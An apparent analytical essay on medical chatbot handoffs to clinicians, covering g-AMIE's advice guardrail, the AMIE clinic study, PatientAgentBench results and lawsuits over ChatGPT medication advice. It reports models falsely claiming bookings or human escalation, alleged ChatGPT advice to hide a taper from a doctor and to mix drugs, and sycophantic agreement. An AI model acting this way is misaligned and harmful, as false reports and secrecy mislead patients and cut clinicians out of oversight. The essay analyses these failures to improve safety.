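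*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports that clinicians seldom had to intervene for safety in the published evaluations of Mo and Therabot. A low intervention rate can mean that the replies were good or that reviewers missed errors. Judging the handoffs would require services to publish how long patients waited, how many reached a clinician and how many got worse in the meantime.

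Vedadi and colleagues object to near-live supervision because the number of available clinicians limits how many patients the chatbot can serve. They propose letting the chatbot finish the interview alone and having a physician review the case later.

### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice

Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with an added guardrail. It must not give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to one person. It works as follows:

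1. A dialogue agent asks about the main complaint, medical history, medicines and allergies. It updates a summary of the case before each reply and uses this to choose the next question.
2. Once it has enough information, it draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which it does not reveal, and asks questions to tell them apart.
3. Before the patient sees any reply, a separate guardrail agent checks it for individualized advice and rewrites it if necessary, making up to three attempts.
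4. The dialogue agent summarises the conversation for the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
5. Another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured or observed (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient.
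6. A physician sees the transcript, note and draft message side by side and can edit the note and message. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

A second agent is useful because patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may answer when it shouldn't. When one simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

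Vedadi and colleagues count a tailored referral as individualized advice, so a strict guardrail would block even "go to A&E now". Someone with signs of a stroke would then finish the interview and wait for a physician to open the case. A real service would need to exempt emergency referrals from the guardrail.

### What 60 simulated cases showed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 scenarios in which actors played patients in text chats. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had recently started independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against individualized advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and a third set of physicians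 evaluated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed the correct diagnosis first (automated grading) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

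The 10% of cases in which g-AMIE broke the rule were all borderline. In one, it told a patient with high blood pressure that a more detailed log of readings would help but that the current one was fine for now. The evaluators found definite advice in none of g-AMIE's conversations, compared with 15% of those conducted by physicians and 5% of those conducted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Before the reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine to have a blood test because the dose needed adjusting.

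Only one evaluator judged whether each conversation contained individualized advice, and raters don't always agree on this. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80%. A company that promises its chatbot gives no individualized advice therefore needs both a definition and examples of such advice.

g-AMIE also asked about more of the red flags that the scenario writers had listed, 64.2% compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. A good clinician would not ask about every item on such a list. But the reviewing physician sees only what the interview found, so a question that g-AMIE skipped may stay unasked unless the reviewer requests a follow-up.

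The comparison with human clinicians is less impressive than it looks in the table. Physicians normally discuss diagnoses as they go, and the ones in this test had no training in withholding them or in consulting by text. g-AMIE followed an unnatural rule better than untrained people did, which doesn't show that it interviews patients better than a doctor working normally.

### What the physician's review added

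The case for a handoff depends on the clinician catching the assistant's mistakes, but independent evaluators thought the reviewing physician made the right decision in only 50% of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was not enough information. They judged the decision right even less often in the human groups, at 40% and 28.3% of cases.

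The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's list of diagnoses improved it in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in about 13. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since a list that starts out very good is more likely to get worse than better. Their edits to the plan improved the follow-up arrangements but tended to make the choice of tests worse.

The physicians sent 93.3% of the messages, so some of the bad decisions may have come from approving too readily. They did check the work, though. They saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half of g-AMIE's cases, and they consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers and evaluators may have imagined different clinics, with different tests available. The reviewers also had only two options, and some told the researchers afterwards that they wanted to contact the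 patient directly or escalate the case.

Physicians need the transcript as well as the note to catch some errors. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper-right abdominal pain out of its note, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer who read only the note would have found this convincing. Such omissions would be easier to spot if the note quoted the patient's words beside each important fact, including anything the patient denied.

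A service could check whether its reviewers approve too readily by occasionally giving them a test case with a known error and counting how many catch it.

### Workload and waiting

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human groups' cases, probably because its notes were longer. The physicians described the work as demanding.

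A 40% saving in doctors' time is useful but modest, since each case still takes more than half as long as a consultation. A doctor who could manage 12 consultations in a shift could review 20 cases instead. Because the review happens later, the doctor and patient also don't have to be available at the same time.

Handing every case to a clinician is impractical. Each week, 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT. If even 1% of them needed a 12-minute review, that would take 600,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 15,000 clinicians.

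The number of cases also affects how long each patient waits, and the wait grows faster than the number of cases. One reviewer who takes 12 minutes per case can handle at most five an hour. Standard queueing theory gives these average waits, assuming that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely:

| Cases per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
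| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 4.5 | 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Going from 4 to 4.5 cases an hour more than doubles the wait. An assistant that hands over mild cases as a precaution therefore delays help for the serious ones. A service can reduce this harm by handling urgent cases first.

### AMIE with real patients

The first test of AMIE in a clinic took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Google announced in October that The Lancet had published the study (Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). One hundred adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment they had already booked, and 98 of them attended it. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their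 clinician.

The supervising physicians watched all 100 chats live and never had to stop one for safety, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and people whose main complaint concerned mental health. No patient needed to go to the emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would have sent someone who did.

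The supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. The study's March preprint reports three such cases. In one, the supervisor asked more about the symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE about the date of an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The numbers are small, but two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, where an unsupervised chatbot could do the most harm.

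After each chat, the supervisor also spoke with the patient to correct errors and answer questions. The study therefore tested AMIE together with a physician who watched throughout, which uses more physician time than it saves. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary appointment.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these (27%) they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. In such cases the patient may have to explain everything again, even if the chatbot conducted a good interview. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the transcript outside their preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient twice.

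Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, they said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them and discussing what to do. The supervisors warned that clinicians might settle on AMIE's suggestions too early. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 55. Its confidence did not predict which lists were right, so adding a confidence score to the summary would not have helped.

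Two patients missed their appointments. One patient's symptoms had gone, and the clinic cancelled the other's video visit because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow it. Both saw their doctor later and came to no harm. A 2% rate of missed follow-up is encouraging, but these patients had booked before they used the chatbot. People who first turn to a chatbot late at night may well miss more appointments.

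Two other patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. An assistant that chooses a clinician from the user's first message could choose the wrong one, so it should confirm what the person wants help with before it sends the case.

### Whether agents start a handoff when they should

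g-AMIE hands over every case. A general assistant has to decide which cases to hand over, and *PatientAgentBench*, a test from Amazon, covers part of that decision. Each model talks to a simulated patient for up to 15 turns and can use 15 tools. These include tools for booking appointments, messaging the patient's doctor and joining a queue for a video visit.

The benchmark has no separate score for escalation. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, grade each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and 3 is a pass. Escalation mainly affects the scores for clinical safety and triage quality. Clinical safety includes recognising urgent symptoms, and a model automatically gets a 1 if it misses an emergency or gives no crisis resources in a mental health emergency. Triage quality covers whether the model asked enough questions and chose the right level of care, from self-care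 to emergency. A third dimension, workflow accuracy, covers whether the model used its tools correctly.

The researchers ran ten models on 1,200 scenarios. These are the pass rates for four of them:

| Model | Clinical safety | Triage quality | Workflow accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% | 58% |

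Even the weaker models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worst when a routine request hid the need to escalate. For example, a patient might ask only to change pharmacy while their record shows suicidal thoughts and several medicines, and the models often made the change without asking how the patient was. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its tools well but passed triage in only 36% of conversations, so a model that carries out handoffs well can still fail to notice when one is needed.

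Models' triage scores fell most with patients who were sceptical, stoical or terse, and some of the weakest models withdrew a correct escalation when the patient objected. People who play down their symptoms are among those a handoff could help most, because they are less likely to act on a referral.

These pass rates are approximate. The two graders were also among the models tested and came first and second overall, although they didn't know which model they were grading. Clinicians who scored a sample of 75 conversations were more lenient than the graders, by almost a full point on clinical safety, so they might have passed more. The benchmark has no simulated clinician, so it can show that a model sent a message to the doctor, but not that a doctor would have read it in time.

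Developers can improve these results without a better model. When the Amazon researchers added clinical screening and safety principles to the instructions and software around a model, pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six dimensions. They also argue that developers should program the assistant to give crisis resources automatically, without relying on the model to include them.

### False promises of human review

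A model's output can also state that a case has been handed over when it has not. In PatientAgentBench, Qwen3-Next-80B often gave confirmation of a booked appointment or requested refill when it had not used the tool. The strongest models did not invent completed tasks, but some Claude models gave patients an appointment date of 2 July when the tool had booked 3 July, so a patient could arrive a day early and not come back.

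A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT made a false promise to Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by lawyers for his mother, ChatGPT had told him that it would escalate the chat for police intervention if he described imminent plans. The lawyers allege that he spent hours giving such details on the day he died, that no human review system existed, and that nobody came.

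These are one side's allegations. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* lists his case among suits filed together. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations in those suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. That response does not address whether ChatGPT promised a review. The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in a California state court.

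Gizmodo published a complaint from another user, who had dangerously high blood pressure and had spent many hours writing with ChatGPT in April 2025. The user wanted to save their writing, not to get medical help. By the user's account, which is the only source, ChatGPT said that it had escalated the issue to human support, that it was contacting support every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming. The same assurances would be dangerous in a medical emergency.

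Falsely telling someone that their case has been passed to a clinician can be worse than offering no handoff, because they may wait for help instead of ringing a crisis line, a friend or 999. The promise also sounds plausible, since real services do pass cases to people and models are trained on many conversations in which a support worker says so.

Telling the model not to make such promises would help. A developer can also have the assistant's software record each handoff as not sent, sent, accepted or expired, and show the user a fixed message for each state. "A nurse has your case" would then appear only after a nurse had accepted it. A second agent could check the model's replies for claims about human help, as g-AMIE's guardrail agent checks for medical advice, and block any reply that didn't match the record. If the product has no way to contact anyone, the assistant should say so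 plainly and give the emergency number.

OpenAI could also make the promise true. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a report on a different lawsuit, says that ChatGPT could not alert relatives or mental health professionals, and that OpenAI was exploring one-click messages or calls to emergency services, friends or family. A one-click call is still a referral, because the user has to press the button, but it removes several steps for someone in distress. Having trained staff read the chats would allow a real handoff, but it would also reduce users' privacy, which they should know before they start.

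### Who is responsible, and from when

In g-AMIE's design, the reviewing physician is accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. This follows how physicians already oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the rules for that oversight vary. Nurse practitioners work independently in parts of the US, while elsewhere they need a written agreement with a physician or continuous supervision.

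Responsibility is harder to assign before a clinician accepts the case. The patient has stopped looking for help, and the clinician may not know that the patient exists. Only the company that runs the assistant knows the case is waiting, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible until a clinician accepts.

A clinician should also have to accept a case deliberately before becoming responsible for it. If responsibility passes as soon as the case reaches an inbox, a company can transfer its liability by sending an email. Under that rule, clinicians in the Boston study would have been responsible for transcripts they had not had a chance to read. When a patient saw a doctor in training, the researchers sent the transcript to the trainee and not to the senior physician who oversaw the final plan. In a real service, whoever is responsible for the case should receive the facts.

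Clinicians also need the power to act on a case before they can reasonably be held responsible for it. They must be able to contact the patient, order tests or send the case elsewhere, which some of g-AMIE's reviewers could not do. They must also be legally allowed to treat someone in the patient's location, as the cancelled video visit showed.

Accepting a case should not make the clinician responsible for everything that went wrong earlier. Suppose the assistant's summary leaves out the patient's blood thinner and the clinician recommends ibuprofen. The clinician could have asked what medicines the patient was taking, but the company supplied a misleading summary. To work out what happened, an investigator would need the original chat, the summary as the clinician saw it, any edits, and a record of when the clinician accepted the case and contacted the patient.

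## Medication changes: the hardest case for a fallback

Asking a chatbot whether to stop a medicine can be riskier than asking it about a headache. The person may feel well when they ask, the harm may come weeks later, and the answer often depends on facts in their medical record. In 2026, two families sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT's advice about drugs.

### How a medicine differs from a symptom

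People can't feel a preventive medicine working. Someone who stops taking it may feel better at first, because the side effects can fade before the illness returns. Suppose a hypothetical medicine lowers the monthly chance of a seizure from 20% to 2%. A person who stops taking it still has an 80% chance of getting through the first month without a seizure, and may conclude that they never needed it. If they tell the assistant that they are well, it has no new reason to object to their stopping.

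An assistant that is unsure about triage can recommend more urgent care, at the risk of a wasted trip. With medicines, however, taking too much or too little can do serious harm. The closest thing to a safe default is usually to keep taking the medicine as prescribed until a pharmacist or the prescriber has looked into the problem. There are exceptions, such as when someone's throat swells after the first dose of an antibiotic. That person needs an ambulance and should not take the second dose.

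The facts that matter also depend on the kind of change:

| Change | Example | Facts that could decide the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting | Ibuprofen for a headache | Other medicines, kidney disease, past ulcers, pregnancy |
| Stopping | A seizure medicine | Why the doctor prescribed it, and what happened when the dose last fell |
| Combining | A sleeping pill after drinking | Everything the person has taken that day, prescribed or not |
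| Re-dosing | Doubling a blood pressure tablet | The current dose, recent readings, kidney function |

Most people can list their tablets, but few know their kidney function. A linked medical record would help with that, but it wouldn't show whether they drank alcohol last night or took a friend's tablet. An assistant therefore often needs both the record and the user's answers, and even with both it is working without a physical examination.

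### General information and personal plans

Asking whether the same reply would suit everyone who takes the medicine helps separate general drug information from a personal plan. For a seizure medicine, "Don't stop this suddenly, because that can bring on seizures" passes this test, but "Take half a tablet less from Monday" does not. A leaflet's instructions for a missed dose are still general information, even if they depend on how late the dose is, because the reader works out which instruction applies.

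OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In its example of a user who feels dizzy, as summarised by the blogger phosseini, the assistant should describe possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and encourage the user to see a professional, but should not attempt a diagnosis.

The line is less clear for warnings. "You take a blood thinner, so ask a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen" is tailored to one person, but a filter should let it through because a tailored warning to check first is much less risky than a tailored instruction to change a prescribed medicine. g-AMIE's guardrail would similarly need to let emergency referrals through.

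Someone may also ask how doctors usually reduce a medicine, then apply the general answer to their own tablets. If they have already mentioned that they want to stop taking it, the assistant should treat the question as part of that decision.

A conversation that isn't about a medicine can still lead someone to stop taking it. Futurism reports one woman's account of her sister, who had managed schizophrenia with medication for years. ChatGPT reportedly told the sister that her diagnosis was wrong, and she stopped her treatment. An escalation trigger based only on drug names could have missed that message.

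### The allegations in Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle woman with epilepsy, had taken the seizure medicine lamotrigine for years. She died on 12 February 2026. That October, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that she went from her regular dose to nothing within weeks by following a schedule created with ChatGPT, and that no doctor had recommended it (KIRO 7, *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication*, 2026).

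WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) gives more of the allegations. Wan had learned that her job was being eliminated. She feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and she asked ChatGPT for help reducing the dose. The parents allege that the chatbot later sped up the reductions, described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

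The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The family claims that the taper contributed to it. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that doctors said the taper was unsafe and could trigger seizures. People with epilepsy can also die this way while taking their medicine, so it may be difficult to prove that the taper caused this death. But the advice can be judged separately, because a plan can be dangerous even if it doesn't cause a death.

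### What each fallback could have done

When Wan asked for help reducing her dose, two of the three triggers were present. The case was dangerous because it involved a seizure medicine, and facts were probably missing, such as what had happened when she missed doses in the past. The third trigger, model uncertainty, may have been absent, since a model can have extensive information about a drug without being able to predict how a particular patient will react to stopping it.

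It would have been better to ask, "Does the doctor who prescribes this know about your memory and speech?" than to give a disclaimer, which would have told her little she didn't know. If the answer was no, the assistant could have explained that doctors often have other options, such as a different dose or medicine, and told her to stay on the current dose until she had spoken to the doctor. It could then have drafted a message to the clinic that described the symptoms and explained that she was looking for work. This is still a referral, but it responds to her reason for asking and leaves her with less to do. In a service with its own clinicians, the assistant could have sent them the same message to start a handoff.

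The alleged schedule was the clearest case for withholding an answer. A disclaimer would still have left Wan with a plan to follow. Asking more questions might have made matters worse, because a schedule tailored to someone's weight, work and sleep looks more trustworthy than a generic one, even though the assistant still can't examine the person or test their blood. If ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, as the parents allege, it could have stopped at that point too.

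When someone reports seizures while cutting down a seizure medicine, that is already a red flag, and the assistant should tell them to get medical help now, before asking questions. It should also suggest that they tell someone nearby what is happening and when to call an ambulance, because a person cannot type during a seizure. A disclaimer does not help at this stage, and a handoff would help only if a clinician could respond at once.

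The alleged advice to keep the plan from her doctor would have undermined both forms of escalation, because a clinician can't correct a plan they don't know about. This is one of the easier failures for a developer to block, since a second model could check each reply for any suggestion that a patient hide a medication change from the prescriber. An assistant can respect a user's privacy without recommending secrecy from the prescriber.

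WPXI reports that, according to the New York Times' reading of the logs, Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it did not. The conversation would still have passed a developer's test that checked only whether it contained a referral.

### Why checks on single messages miss a growing risk

A safety check usually looks at one message or reply, or at the last few. Suppose that someone who has started cutting down a medicine has a 0.5% chance of a serious problem. They then report poor sleep, twitching, a strange taste and a blank moment, each in a different week. Suppose also that each sign is 1.5 times as common among people heading for a serious problem, and that the signs are independent. With the 2% escalation threshold used for headaches, the result depends on whether the assistant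 adds the signs up:

| Signs reported so far | Chance if the assistant considers only the latest sign | Chance if it considers all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

An assistant that judges each message separately never reaches the threshold, while one that adds up the signs across messages reaches it at the fourth. The numbers are invented, and real signs tend to occur together, so each new one would add less than the table assumes. In someone with epilepsy, a blank moment might also warrant urgent attention by itself. Still, the table shows how an assistant can respond poorly to a series of messages even when each reply is reasonable.

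Asking repeatedly also raises the chance of an unsafe reply. If an assistant replies safely 99% of the time, and each reply is independent, someone who asks 158 times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁸). Keeping that chance below 10% would require safe replies more than 99.9% of the time. A person who wants to stop their medicine may act on an unsafe reply that agrees with them.

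Replies in the same conversation are not really independent, because the model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, and this probably makes things worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives a model's previous messages no authority and instructs the model not to let them change how it interprets higher-level principles. So an assistant that helped with a taper on Monday should be ready to object on Tuesday, even though this means contradicting itself to someone who has come to trust it. Models that give way to a patient's objections may be just as prone to sticking with their own earlier advice.

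Long conversations are also a problem. According to the same document, ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process. The system then cuts the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. The Straits Times reported that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. It is not known whether such cuts affected the advice she received, but at that rate an early mention of a seizure could easily be thousands of messages back.

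Tests of health chatbots are much shorter than this. Even the 15-turn conversations in PatientAgentBench can't show whether a model will still object to a dangerous plan in the fourth week. A test for that would need a simulated patient who comes back over many sessions, reports weak signs one at a time and keeps asking for reassurance. It should score the worst reply as well as the average one.

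### Keeping track of a medication change

A developer could keep a short medication log outside the chat. For each medicine, it would record the prescribed dose, any change the user has made or plans to make, whether a clinician agreed to it, symptoms since the change, and any referral the assistant has made. The assistant would check the whole log before each reply, so it could still take a dangerous change into account if earlier messages were dropped from the chat history.

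The trigger should then stay on until someone resets it, which engineers call a latch. If a user reports cutting a seizure medicine without medical advice, the assistant should treat later messages about sleep, mood or twitching as possible effects of the cut until a clinician has reviewed it. The user could falsely say that a doctor has agreed, but asking for the doctor's instructions would at least catch misunderstandings.

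People may start to ignore repeated warnings, so the latch should mainly change what the assistant does. The assistant should not encourage further reductions, and it should follow up on the last referral. Asking "Did you manage to reach the clinic?" is more useful than repeating the advice to see a doctor. If the person couldn't reach anyone, the assistant can suggest another way to get help.

The number of questions can itself be a reason to hand over. Someone who has asked ten times whether a medication change is safe is clearly still worried despite reassurance. An assistant can recognize that this person needs to talk to someone even if it hasn't identified the medical problem.

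A log like this contains sensitive information, so users should be able to see, correct and delete it. When a user deletes it, the assistant should explain that this removes some protection.

### A fatal drug combination

The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over his fatal overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested he could add an allergy medicine. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the exchanges took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive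 and acute situations.

The danger in a case like this comes from combining the drugs, so checking each one separately could miss it, especially if the user mentions them in different messages. The user's conversation history can also make the advice more dangerous. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the family's complaint alleges ChatGPT built on earlier conversations and did not merely answer isolated questions. An assistant that remembers which drugs someone likes to take should also remember which ones they took that afternoon. If the person has already mixed the drugs, the assistant should refer them to emergency care.

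The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first refused Nelson's questions about drugs and that an updated model began coaching him in 2024. PPC Land reports that the family attributes this change to instructions in GPT-4o's Model Spec to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use and to avoid seeming preachy. A court may not accept that the wording caused the replies, since a model's behaviour also depends on its training. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that GPT-4o was known for telling users what they wanted to hear and that OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

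If the account of the refusals is right, an update removed a safeguard that had been working. Retiring the old model doesn't prevent another update from doing the same. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a set of dangerous medication conversations and testing every new model on them before release.

### Should personal medication advice be off limits?

Both families argue that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes this claim in the Wan case, where it rests on the tapering schedule. The argument implies that a chatbot should not write such a schedule, however good it is. The Nelson family's lawyers go further. In a Tech Justice Law Project statement, director Meetali Jain calls for OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight have shown it to be safe.

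OpenAI's terms already contain something like a ban, but it applies to users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that people may not use the service for tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and interprets this as a way to shift liability to users. When rumours spread in 2025 that ChatGPT had stopped answering medical questions, The Decoder reported that its behaviour had not changed. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand medical topics. So the terms are no evidence that the model will decline to write a plan.

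OpenAI's Model Spec sets the rules for the model and ranks them by authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Below these are developer rules, which companies building on the model can override; user rules, which users can override too; and guidelines, which context alone can override. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" was at developer level.

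The rule was therefore a default that outside developers could switch off, though ChatGPT users could not do so by asking. There are good reasons to let developers do this. A clinic, for example, might want the model to draft a dose change for a pharmacist to approve, which a root-level ban would prevent.

If the Wan allegations are accurate and a similar rule still applied, the main failure was that the model broke the rule. Moving the rule to root level would not by itself have made the model follow it. The October 2025 Spec, published less than four months before Wan died, says OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect it. A firm limit needs enforcement outside the model, such as a separate check that blocks personal schedules for high-risk medicines.

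The October 2025 version also contains principles that favour each side. It aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and it treats causing direct physical harm as a matter for root-level rules. It gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, and says a model can reduce the risk of such errors by avoiding mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. This approach is reasonable for a wrong number but helps less with a taper, because a plan can be factually correct and still be wrong for the person following it.

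In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on supporting human agency and a subsection on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

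When someone wants to stop a medicine, human agency could favour helping with their choice, while harm minimisation requires the model to account for foreseeable consequences, such as a seizure. The model needs to use context to judge how much risk has built up, as well as to understand the person's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers that teach little about difficult cases. A request for a tapering schedule from someone who can't reach their doctor would be a good difficult example to add.

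Courts and legislators may settle part of the dispute. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the core question in such suits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. A court would also weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product. That favours a narrow limit, because ChatGPT would lose very little usefulness by blocking personal tapering schedules but a great deal by blocking all drug information. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would set out who is legally responsible, including developers, when AI errors in medical care harm patients.

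### Access, autonomy and people who will stop anyway

The best objection to a firm limit is that some people will change their medicine whatever the assistant does. They may not be able to afford an appointment, or they may have intolerable side effects and months to wait for the next one. If the assistant refuses to discuss stopping, they may stop suddenly, which is the most dangerous way to stop some medicines.

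Whether a chatbot's schedule for stopping a medicine reduces harm depends on how many extra people stop because of it. Suppose 100 people ask for a schedule. Without one, 30 would stop suddenly, and 20% of those, or 6 people, would come to serious harm. If following the schedule halves the risk to 10%, fewer people are harmed only if fewer than 60 follow it. More than that could well do so, because the schedule makes stopping look medically approved. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely differ between medicines.

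The assistant can explain that stopping suddenly is dangerous, help the person find a cheaper or faster way to reach a prescriber, and list the signs that mean they should get help at once. These steps are better than either writing a tapering schedule or refusing to talk, because they could reduce the number of people who stop suddenly without encouraging anyone else to stop.

Some people stop taking a medication only because they have run out. They need to know how to get an emergency supply, and a pharmacist is often the right person to ask. Tanatarova cites an October Pew survey in which most Americans were content for AI to refill prescriptions. Helping with refills may keep more people from stopping without planning to than any warning would, but the assistant still has to notice when a routine refill needs a clinician's attention.

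Autonomy is a separate argument, because people are entitled to refuse treatment even when they have a good doctor. Doctors also make mistakes. *Debugging my doctor*, a personal essay, describes severe symptoms that became catastrophic after a new provider halved the dose of a medicine, and credits ChatGPT with helping to undo the harm. This is one unverified account, but a patient with a bad prescription benefits from learning that the medicine could be causing the symptoms.

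A narrow limit would preserve most of that benefit. The assistant would withhold only the personal schedule. It could still explain what the medicine does, which side effects people report and what questions to ask a doctor, and it could help the person ask for a second opinion. Withholding the schedule restricts autonomy a little, but an informed choice to stop a seizure medicine depends on facts about the person's own risk that the assistant usually can't supply.

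The limit should also be stricter for some medicines than for others. Someone who wants to stop a daily vitamin doesn't need a pharmacist's approval. Pharmacists and doctors could list the medicines that can kill or disable someone if changed wrongly, including seizure medicines, blood thinners, insulin and long-term steroids. A clinician would have to approve any personal plan for changing a medicine on the list. For other prescribed medicines, the assistant could ask more questions and give the kind of advice found in the medicine's leaflet.

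### Bringing in a pharmacist

Dr Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova quotes, advises people never to use AI to change, stop or double up on a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. A pharmacist is often quicker to reach, because many pharmacies will talk to people without an appointment. The pharmacist can also check for interactions and has a record of what the pharmacy has dispensed. But that record may not include medicines from elsewhere, and for a complicated case such as epilepsy, the pharmacist may have to contact the prescriber.

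A handoff to a pharmacist needs a different summary from a triage handoff. It should list each medicine with the prescribed dose and the dose the person actually takes. It should also give the change the person wants, their reason, any change already made and when, and symptoms since then. For someone with Wan's problem, the reason matters most. A pharmacist who reads only "wants to stop lamotrigine" is likely to say no. If the summary adds "has trouble with memory and speech, and is afraid of not finding work", the pharmacist can help with those problems.

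The user may refuse the handoff, perhaps because they expect a lecture or fear losing their driving licence. In an ordinary case, the assistant shouldn't contact a pharmacist without their knowledge, and it shouldn't punish them by ending the conversation. It can ask what worries them, offer to help them call anonymously, and keep the handoff trigger active. It should also say plainly that it won't write the schedule, so that they don't keep rephrasing the request.
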